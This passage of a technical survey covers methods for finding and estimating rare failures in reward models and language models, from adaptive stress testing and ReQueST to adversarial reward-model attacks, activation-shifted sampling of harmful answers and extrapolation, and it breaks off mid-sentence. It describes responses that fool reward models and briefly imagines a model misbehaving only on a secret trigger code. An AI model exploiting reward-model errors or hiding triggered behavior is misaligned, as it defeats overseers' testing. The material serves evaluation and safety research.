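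The search also needs a label for every trajectory it tries. Running 2,000 simulations for each of 100 starting conditions requires 200,000 labels, which is practical for an automatic collision test but not for human reviewers. A tester who has no such automatic check can search with a cheaper judge and have people check the results.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used this approach for language models, but looked for poor responses rather than dangerous ones. They trained a language model to write responses that received a high score, R₁, from the target reward model and a low score, R₂, from a second reward model. The reward was R₁ − λR₂ when R₁ exceeded the average score of normal responses to the same prompt, and much lower otherwise.

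The researchers attacked three leading reward models and had people compare the resulting responses with normal ones. People agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

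In a separate test with another reward model as the reference, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. It never succeeded when the researchers removed the minimum score, which supports requiring acceptance as well as disagreement. The share of errors confirmed also depended on the judge. For the reward model where people confirmed 83% of the errors, the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

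Bukharin and colleagues note that their method can miss a bad response if both reward models score it highly. Unlike adaptive stress testing, the method has no likelihood term in its reward to favor text that a model would ordinarily write, so it can find severe errors that almost never come up in use. Adding the log-probability of each token under the original model to the reward would favor more realistic errors.

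### Why the most likely failure is not a failure rate

In the braking example, the search returns x = 4.5, the most likely point at which the reward model makes a scoring error. The base distribution has a density of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ there, but the joint error rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Density is probability per unit of x, so measuring braking in units half as large would halve the density and leave the error rate unchanged.

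The search result also doesn't show how far the errors extend. If another reward model made errors only between 4.5 and 4.51, the search would return the same point with the same density, but that model's error rate would be about 22 times lower.

The density of a longer trajectory is a product over many steps, so it can be extremely small. One near collision in the aircraft study had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that readers can easily mistake such figures for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

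Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. If the search found the most likely failure, its probability bounds that of each other failure, but not their total probability, because many less likely failures can together be more probable than the most likely one.

### Turning failures into an estimate

The search result does show where to sample. In the braking example, a normal proposal centered at 4.5 gave the joint error rate to within 10% with about 510 samples. Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, use the same idea for whole trajectories. They shift the distribution of each disturbance so that it centers on the failure found, and then apply importance sampling. If a*ₜ is the disturbance at step t of that failure and natural disturbances average zero, the proposal is:

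q(aₜ) = ε b(aₜ) + (1 − ε) b(aₜ − a*ₜ)

With ε = 5%, each step has a 5% chance of using the original distribution. This keeps each step's importance weight below 20, but an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so a ten-step episode can have a weight of up to 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion. Drawing 5% of episodes entirely from the original distribution and the rest from the shifted one would keep every episode's weight below 20.

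A proposal built around one failure mostly finds similar failures. If the search has found several kinds of failure, the tester can build a proposal around each, pick one at random for each episode and use it throughout. Switching at every step would not work if, for example, one proposal pushed an aircraft left and another pushed it right, because the pushes would cancel out.

Lipkis and Agogino also train a failure policy, a neural network that takes any state and returns the next disturbance on the most likely path to failure from that state. It can start from many conditions and learn several kinds of failure. They report that such a policy caused a failure 97% of the time in a test of collision-avoidance software for small drones. To estimate a rate, they center each disturbance on the policy's choice instead of on a recorded failure.

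The estimate was tested on a simple problem with a known answer. An aircraft approaches a runway and fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the center line. Its starting offset has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of ten gusts moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million sampled episodes, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would need about 20 trillion episodes to get the same standard error.

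The true uncertainty was much larger than this standard error, because the method changed the gusts but drew the starting offsets from their natural distribution. About half of the failure probability comes from approaches that start more than 0.53 units off center, and only about one approach in 9 million does. Even with ideal sampling of the gusts, 10 million episodes would give a relative error of about 300%. Most samples contain too few of these starts, so they underestimate both the failure probability and the standard error. If the proposal also shifted the starting offsets and was centered on the most likely failure on each side of the runway, only about 840 episodes would be needed for a relative error of 10%.

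Lipkis and Agogino also caution that a failure policy that has not finished learning leads consistently to underestimates, and that longer episodes make a good proposal harder to construct.

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaced importance sampling with a Markov chain. The chain starts from the failure found by the search and repeatedly proposes a random change to the disturbances that caused it. It rejects any change that no longer leads to failure. It always accepts a change that leads to a more likely failure, and accepts one that leads to a less likely failure with a probability equal to the new failure's likelihood divided by the current one's. Over time, the chain produces failures in proportion to their likelihood.

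The researchers estimated the failure probability by running chains on a series of distributions that change gradually from the base distribution to one containing only failures. They tested this on a drone whose altitude drifts at random. After 100,000 search episodes and 10 million samples, the estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², and the true value was 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The standard error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. Over 1,000 repetitions, the logarithms of the estimates averaged 0.7 standard errors too high, which the researchers could not fully explain.

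A tester can use the chain to measure a reward model's conditional miss rate directly. The tester defines a failure as a trajectory that the reference label marks as dangerous, generates such trajectories with the chain, and calculates the share that the reward model accepts. This doesn't require importance weights or the overall probability of danger. In the braking example, a chain would need more than the 830 dangerous trajectories that independent sampling needs, because each trajectory in a chain resembles the one before it. If the chain started with one kind of danger and never reached another, the measured miss rate would apply only to the first kind.

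## Generating dangerous trajectories to test and correct reward models

A developer can correct a reward model's scoring errors by labeling the mis-scored trajectories and retraining on them. Adaptive stress testing can supply such trajectories, but it needs a simulator, and many tasks have none. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which learns a simulator from recorded behavior and generates unusual trajectories in it for a person to label.

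### How ReQueST works

The method needs recordings of behavior, but the recordings don't need rewards. It has six steps:

1. Train a trajectory model on the recordings. One part generates starting states, and another predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ.
2. Train a first reward model on a few labeled demonstrations. It consists of four neural networks that classify each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward, such as 1, 0 and −10.
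3. Generate four trajectories, each maximizing a different measure of usefulness J.
4. Ask a person to label every step of these trajectories.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 3 until the person is satisfied with its scores.
6. Deploy an agent that uses the trajectory model to plan ahead and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

| J(τ) is high when | Purpose of the label |
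|---|---|
| the four networks disagree | to settle cases where the reward model is uncertain |
| the predicted reward is high | to expose bad behavior that the reward model would reward |
| the predicted reward is low | to add unsafe steps, which are rare in ordinary data |
| the trajectory is unlike any labeled so far | to cover behavior that the other measures miss |

Trajectories with a high predicted reward are the most direct test for scoring errors, because a person only has to judge whether they are dangerous.

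Each generated trajectory maximizes:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The constant λ determines how realistic the trajectory has to be. In the braking example, log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant. Suppose J(x) = x, so harder braking counts as more useful. The maximum is then at x = 1/λ. With λ = 1, the person would see ordinary braking at x = 1. With λ = 0.2, they would see x = 5, which the reward model wrongly accepts. With λ = 0.01, they would see x = 100, harder than any car can brake.

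### Differences from a search for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing maximizes a similar sum but replaces J with a bonus for reaching a failure and a penalty for not reaching one. Calculating J requires only the reward model and earlier data, so ReQueST needs no reference labels during the search. A person labels four trajectories per round, whereas adaptive stress testing needs a verdict on every trajectory it tries. However, ReQueST cannot direct its search toward trajectories that are actually dangerous, and many of those with the highest predicted reward may be good.

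The two methods also weigh likelihood differently. Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood only to choose among failures. The trajectory ReQueST produces depends on λ, the weight on likelihood, and may be neither likely nor an error.

The probability p(τ) accounts for the starting state and how the environment responds to each action, but not how likely the policy is to choose those actions. A trajectory in which a robot deliberately drives off a cliff can have a high p(τ) if the robot then falls as expected. Maximizing log p(τ) therefore favors physically plausible trajectories, even if no sensible policy would produce them. In adaptive stress testing, by contrast, the policy chooses its own actions, and the likelihood measures how natural the disturbances are.

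### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner farthest from the trap and rarely went near it. In the test, the agent started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap to reach the goal.

The baseline methods used labeled real trajectories from the training setup, produced either by a random policy or by one that maximized the current reward model. Their reward models recognized no unsafe states, and the deployed agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state in the test data, even though no agent had visited one during training. Its deployed agent never entered the trap.

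ReQueST also corrected an error in the reward model before deployment. The demonstrations had led the reward model to predict that moving past the goal toward the far corner was good, so trajectories with high predicted reward ended in that corner. The user labeled these trajectories neutral, and later ones ended inside the goal.

The map task favored ReQueST. ReQueST used hand-coded rules of movement, so it did not have to learn a trajectory model. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, which made the trap easy to reach. When the test used the same starting corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

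The best value of λ differed between the three tasks:

| Task | Change between training and test | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Map with a trap | agent starts in the opposite corner | 0 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | intermediate |
| Car Racing, a video game | none | ∞ (each state must follow from the trajectory model) |

If the test environment differs greatly from the training environment, the most useful examples are ones that the training environment would almost never produce, and a high λ rules them out. In Car Racing, the two environments were similar, and the researchers note that unrealistic images can be hard for a person to label. Removing the queries with low predicted reward hurt most in this game, because without them the car seldom left the road.

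The "users" in all these tests were programs that labeled behavior by the true reward, so the tests left out the mistakes people make when they misread an image or lose concentration. The trajectory model for Car Racing was trained on random driving. In a real car, collecting that data could cause the accidents the method is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can reuse one trajectory model for many tasks, and could train it on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

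### Human labels and safe recordings

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), a team mainly from DeepMind, tried both human labels and safe recordings. Their agent collected three apples in a simulated arena, seen from a first-person view. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, it had to avoid touching two blocks, and the distance between the blocks set its reward.

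Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and their recordings trained the trajectory model. Labeling took another 10 hours. A contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve showing how good the behavior was at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 were those the first reward model scored highest or lowest, as far as the researchers could find.

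In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 even in the best case. All the ReQueST falls happened because contractors made mistakes while recording. The trained ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the process with new labels. The agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had given the lowest score whenever the agent came close to the edge, so the reward model could learn from near misses. Some dangers have no near misses, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the only warning is the moment the grip opens. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead.

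In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in the recordings, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers. They also replaced the automatic search with a person who played Car Racing inside the learned simulator for five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times. The researchers then cut the recorded play into clips for labeling.

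ReQueST's search took more than three minutes to generate each clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model. The player's clips were more varied, and the resulting agent scored higher in the game, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.06). The two agents did not differ detectably in time spent off the road. That time fell when labelers also marked each clip as safe or unsafe and training gave more weight to preferences based on safety.

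The repair depended on accurate safety labels. The version with safety marks lost little performance when the researchers corrupted 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips, but it failed once more than 15% of the comparisons involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, REFORM, uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model toward responses that the reward model mis-scores.

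To find harmful responses with high scores, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step, they take its five most probable next tokens and choose the one that maximizes:

reward of the response so far + α × log-probability of the token

The log-probability keeps the text readable, much as λ log p(τ) keeps ReQueST's trajectories plausible. The method can also find good responses with low scores by starting with a normally trained model and choosing tokens that lower the reward, but only the search for harmful responses can find dangerous scoring errors.

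The researchers measured whether each response was still clearly good or bad according to a strong language model, how readable it was, and how often responses reversed the reward model's ranking. A harmful response reversed the ranking if it scored higher than the original good response to the same prompt. REFORM was better than random edits or prompting a language model at finding good responses with low scores, but the simpler methods did about as well at finding harmful responses with high scores. When REFORM considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more of these errors but produced less readable text.

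To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs they expected to have the most influence. They corrected the ranking of the variants that fooled the reward model, added them to the training data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The training sets grew by about 10%.

On 512 ordinary test pairs from each of two datasets, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first (about three pairs) and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the second (about nine pairs). Training the existing reward model further on only the new examples worked much worse, reducing accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to chance.

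The new reward models were also less sensitive, on average, to padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings in responses. In a workshop version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average. They do not claim that the models are robust to every change, because the search cannot generate all possible failures.

### Why the errors found do not give an error rate

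Bukharin and colleagues also retrained reward models on the errors their search had found, adding about 1,000 examples. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. The retrained models therefore resist that particular search, but errors the search cannot find could still be common in use.

A success rate can be just as misleading. REFORM's rate of reversed rankings is the share of prompts for which the search found an error. If every prompt had one harmful response that the reward model accepted, a perfect search would score 100%, even if a language model wrote each of those responses only once in a billion attempts.

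Held-out examples from the search do not solve the problem either. Rahtz and colleagues set aside some of their labeled clips and found that the reward model's error on them poorly predicted how well the agent would perform, partly because the clips did not represent the states the agent later visited. They eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which a developer could not do if failures were dangerous. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that a reward model trained heavily on adversarial examples had a higher loss on held-out data than the original but produced better language models.

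### What a developer would have to record

To estimate a rate, the developer has to draw trajectories at random and record the probability of each one under both the proposal and the base distribution. REFORM always takes the highest-scoring token, so it produces one response per prompt and gives every other response a probability of zero. No weighting can correct for that. A version suited to estimation could draw each token at random, with probability proportional to:

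(probability under the base model) × exp(β × reward of the response so far)

A larger β would favor high-scoring responses more strongly. The sampler would have to draw from the whole vocabulary, because drawing from only five tokens would exclude some errors.

For ReQueST, the developer could sample the agent's actions from a proposal distribution and weight each action by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal. Any errors in the learned dynamics model would carry over to the estimate. Clips made by a human player cannot be weighted this way because nobody knows how likely the player was to take those actions.

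The reference labels must come from a judge that was not used in the search. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, guide their search with a second reward model. Some of the responses they find will be good responses that the second model misjudged, so using that model as the reference would count its mistakes as errors in the first model.

A developer who already has a large pool of trajectories can use a related method to save labels. *Active Testing* (2021) chooses which test examples to label, favoring those likely to be informative. A plain average over the chosen examples would be biased, so the method chooses at random with known probabilities and weights the results. If q is the probability of choosing a particular example as the m-th of M labels from a pool of N, its weight is:

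1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The weight is 1 when every remaining example is equally likely to be chosen, and about 1/(Nq) when the pool is much larger than the number of labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds predictions from a model that takes little compute to run. The method uses these predictions only to reduce the variance of the estimate, because substituting them for the missing labels would generally introduce bias.

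These methods need fewer labels, but they cannot find errors that are not in the pool. In the braking example, a pool of a million ordinary trajectories would contain only about three scoring errors. The developer could instead fill the pool with trajectories sampled from a proposal distribution that makes dangerous ones more likely, and multiply each trajectory's importance weight by its labeling weight.

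### Measuring again after retraining

An estimated error rate applies only to one version of the reward model. Berrada and colleagues, for example, define their task as evaluating a fixed model. Retraining can remove the known errors and introduce others.

In the braking example, suppose a search finds errors between 4.5 and 5, and retraining corrects all of them. If nothing else changed, the joint error rate would fall from 3.4 to 0.29 per million. But if the new reward model also wrongly accepts outcomes between 4 and 4.1, which the old one rejected, the rate would rise to 11.3 per million, even though the new model passes every test built from the old errors.

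A developer who had kept the whole importance sample could detect this. Of the 510 samples from the proposal centered at 4.5, about 18 would fall between 4 and 4.1. Rescoring all 510 with the new reward model would estimate the new rate with a relative error of about 22%, without new simulations or labels. A developer who had kept only the old errors would have no examples from that range.

This works only if the developer has not retrained the reward model on the sample. Otherwise, the retrained model may have learned to score those trajectories correctly while still making mistakes on similar ones, in which case the estimate will be too low. The developer should therefore set aside part of the sample at random before looking for errors to correct.

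Errors found in one reward model may also not help much in testing another. When Bukharin and colleagues tried their adversarial responses on other reward models, few worked, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. After retraining, a developer should therefore rescore the old sample and also run a new search, then adjust the proposal if the search finds errors in trajectories that the proposal rarely samples.

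## Estimating rare failures in language model outputs

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Anyone who can run a language model can generate a response and calculate its exact probability without building a simulator. If response y to prompt x was generated by an altered model q instead of the original model p, its importance weight is p(y | x)/q(y | x), and running both models on the same text gives both probabilities. The difficulty is the number of possible responses. GPT-2, a small early model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

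### Rare prompts and rare responses

Chance enters twice, in the prompt a user sends and in the response the model draws. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in use and Q(x) the probability that a response to x is a failure. Then:

overall failure rate = Σ P(x) Q(x)

A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure one time in a million. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt would eventually reveal a failure in the second case but would almost certainly miss it in the first.

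*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per prompt. The researchers sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without trying to bypass the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

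The wording of the prompt matters just as much. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

A tester can estimate the overall rate by drawing prompts from P(x), estimating Q(x) for each and averaging the results. Precise estimates of Q(x) don't help if the sample lacks the prompts that cause failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure half the time. Such prompts add 5 failures per million outputs to the overall rate, but a sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing one.

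The estimates can also help predict Q(x) for the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(t) is the share of prompts with Q(x) of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has Q(x) above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the rephrased requests and predicted the other 70% well. They split the requests at random, so most of the test prompts were very similar to some in the first 30%. Predictions for unfamiliar prompts would be harder.

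Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the case where only the prompt is random. Their models had one, two or four layers and always output the most probable next token. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random prompts, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

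### Sampling from altered models

To estimate Q(x) for one prompt, a tester can use an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. The copy should fail more often than the original while still writing similar text.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters the model by shifting its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, in a direction associated with harmful answers. To keep the altered model close to the original, the method can mix the two models' token probabilities at every step, and it can switch to the original after a set number of tokens. After the switch, tokens are sampled with their original probabilities, so only the earlier tokens affect the importance weight.

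The researchers used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the handover point. They generated responses under many random settings and picked the setting that gave the harmful responses the highest weighted log-probability. They chose the setting using 10% of the requests, then applied it to all of them. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 altered responses with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary responses. The two generally agreed, and across all its tests the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

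This comparison cannot check the smallest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². At a rate of one in 10,000, the ordinary sample contains one harmful answer on average, and the researchers left out requests for which it contained none.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses events that are easier to check, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short output. At each step, the model assigns that token a probability, even when it samples a different token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, so even samples without the token are informative. For the rarest events, with probabilities around one in a billion, the resulting reference values had relative errors of about 1%.

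The method makes the event more common by retraining a copy of the model. In each of 300 rounds, it draws 128 responses from the copy and adjusts the copy's parameters to increase a surrogate, a smooth signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. It also penalizes the copy for token probabilities that differ from the original's. The method strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are more even than necessary.

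A formula for the sample size shows why the copy must not simply fail as often as possible. Let r be the share of the copy's responses that are failures. Let χ² measure how much the mix of failures differs from the natural mix, with zero meaning no difference. A relative error of e then takes:

N = ((1 + χ²)/r − 1) / e²

In the braking example, the proposal centered at 4.5 has r = 0.5 and χ² of about 2, so it needs the 510 samples calculated earlier to reach a relative error of 10%. A proposal that also produced errors half the time, but in their natural proportions, would need only 100 samples.

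The surrogate doesn't have to define the event. For the single-token events, it was the token's average log-probability. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the researchers suggest a surrogate that responds to the delete command alone. This would also favor some harmless attempts, but the final count excludes those. A surrogate that didn't respond to one kind of failure would be a bigger problem, because the copy might then almost never produce that failure.

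The study covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. An estimate counted as accurate if it came within a factor of ten of the true probability at least 95% of the time. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training to reach that accuracy, compared with 92 million for random sampling. Including training, it still used about 950 times less compute.

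Training the copy is worthwhile only for rare events. In a harder test, three particular tokens had to appear in order within ten tokens:

| Probability of the sequence | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12-fold | none (59 times more compute) |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

When the three tokens could appear in any order, the best reduction in total compute was 11-fold, because the copy had to cover every order. The required accuracy was also loose, since an estimate of 10⁻⁸ would count as accurate if the true probability were anywhere between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

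*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses safety training to get the altered model. It compares a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then reverses the change by an adjustable amount, α. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the model before fine-tuning is at α = 0, and larger values usually make failures more common. The method needs only the token probabilities of both versions, with no examples of the failure or further training.

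Their tests used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write secure code, and an automatic check for insecure answers. Reweighting sometimes failed badly when the model had to write whole functions. In one case, direct sampling found a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but the reweighted estimate was 1.6 in a million. The altered model failed often enough, but its failures included none of the insecure programs that direct sampling found.

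### Dividing a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester chooses levels L₁ to L_K of a graded score S, with the last level at the threshold for the event. The event's probability is then a product:

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_K₋₁)

In the braking example, the score is x and the scoring errors begin at 4.5. Five levels with a 10% chance each bring the tester close:

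| Level of x | Chance of reaching it from the level before | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 10⁻¹ |
| 2.33 | 10% | 10⁻² |
| 3.09 | 10% | 10⁻³ |
| 3.72 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 4.26 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 34% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The adaptive version finds the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N samples from the base distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that a fixed share of them reach, such as the top 10%.
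3. Discard the samples below the level and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a sample below the level, so that they spread out over the region above it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the event, and multiply the shares.

If the samples at each level were independent, 1,000 per level would give a relative error of about 22%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 28,000 samples in total. That is far more than the 510 needed with a good proposal distribution, but the tester doesn't have to find such a distribution.

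Step 4 is awkward for text because changing one token usually turns a sentence into nonsense. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's final-layer activations instead of its prompt. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that random prompts produce, then applies splitting to that distribution. The graded score is the margin by which the model prefers the target token to the highest-scoring other token, so the event occurs when the margin reaches zero.

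One study used Wu and Hilton's test to compare importance sampling over prompts with splitting. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because none of the sampled prompts produced them. Splitting returned zero less often, but its estimate depends on the distribution fitted to the activations, and it may count activations that no real prompt could produce.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, change the text itself. Their algorithm cuts a response at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its graded score. This is a Markov chain, like those that Kroese and colleagues and Lipkis and Agogino used. It samples from a tilted version of the base distribution:

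p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(−λ S(y))

A negative λ favors high scores and a positive λ favors low ones. The researchers ran chains at ten strengths in each direction, then reweighted and combined the results to recover the original distribution.

They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and estimated how often it writes text that is hard to read. They scored the text with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary responses, the chains reached scores with probability densities orders of magnitude below those that ordinary sampling could measure. Many of the least readable texts repeated one syllable over and over, yet the model assigned them fairly high probabilities. In the far tail, doubling the chain length changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers expect only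 the order of magnitude to be right.

This method uses only the model's completions, not its weights or token probabilities, but it needs a score that changes gradually. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested it on single-token events, with 38% more compute than the paper's own method. The chains found no events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Another way to use partial progress is to give promising responses more continuations while they are still incomplete. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from physics that does this:

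1. Start N responses to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend each response by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial responses into bins, so that those with similar prospects of ending in the event are together.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its responses in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
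5. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete, and add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

Suppose 2 of 100 partial responses look promising. After step 4, the promising bin has 50 responses with a weight of 0.0004 each, and the ordinary bin has 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. If 5 of the 50 promising responses end in the event and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without the extra copies, the two promising responses, each with a 10% chance of ending in the event, would produce 0.2 events on average.

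The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins because each bin keeps its total weight and the original model generates all the text. Poor bins only make the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues found that a toxicity score gives little information about the first few words of a response, so they grouped responses by the model's activations at first and switched to the score later.

The test used a slightly larger TinyStories model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. It was repeated 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The best versions had about half the variance of random sampling, while using the score alone throughout gave more than twice the variance. The paper's version of the shifted-activation method also had higher variance than random sampling.

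Liu and colleagues report that the average estimate over 40 runs was off by 1% for one weighted ensemble and by 35% for shifted activations, but this difference could easily be chance. The averages have standard errors of about 26% and 47%, and the reference value came from only 13 toxic stories.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B cover three events that are not very rare, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more likely events, 1,024 ordinary samples would have been about as precise as the weighted ensemble, or more precise. The ensemble has a clear advantage only for the rarest event.

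A stronger reason to use weighted ensembles is that their samples remain useful when the definition of the event changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues set up each method for toxicity scores of at least 5, then used the same samples to estimate how often scores were at least 3. The weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods with altered proposals gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the higher scores. A developer who lowers a reward model's acceptance threshold similarly broadens the event to include lower scores.

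### Extrapolating beyond the observed failures

All of these sampling methods give an estimate of zero if the event never occurs in the sample. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of an output that never occurred in the sample.

The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n random prompts and records the final activations. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of the resulting n² artificial activations that would produce the target token.

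Suppose that the token ranks first only when both parts are unusual, and that each part is unusual once in 10,000 prompts. Among 65,536 prompts, each part would be unusual about 6.6 times, but both would almost certainly never be unusual in the same prompt. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which are artificial failures. The resulting estimate of one in 100 million is correct if the parts are independent. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and then the estimate can be badly wrong.

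In Wu and Hilton's tests, both types of method were better than random sampling, and importance sampling was generally better than extrapolation. They still argue for working on extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure. That makes it at least as hard as the search used in adversarial training, where developers look for failures and train on them. If a model misbehaved only when it saw a long secret code, a search would probably never find the code, and the estimate would be zero.

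A developer could also train the model to lower the extrapolated probability without having any examples of the failure, whereas lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to training on failures already found. Extrapolation depends on the ordinary activations containing some sign of the danger. If the secret code activated a part of the model that ordinary prompts never affect, extrapolation would miss it too.

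The comparison partly depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero. When this measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better than splitting when the measure penalized underestimates heavily.

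Another kind of extrapolation uses failures in altered models. Reichherzer and colleagues credit Pernice and Aranguri (2026) with a method that measures failure rates in several models on a path between the target and a less safe variant, fits a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, and extends the line to the target.

Reichherzer and colleagues need only one point on the path. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is an average over failures:

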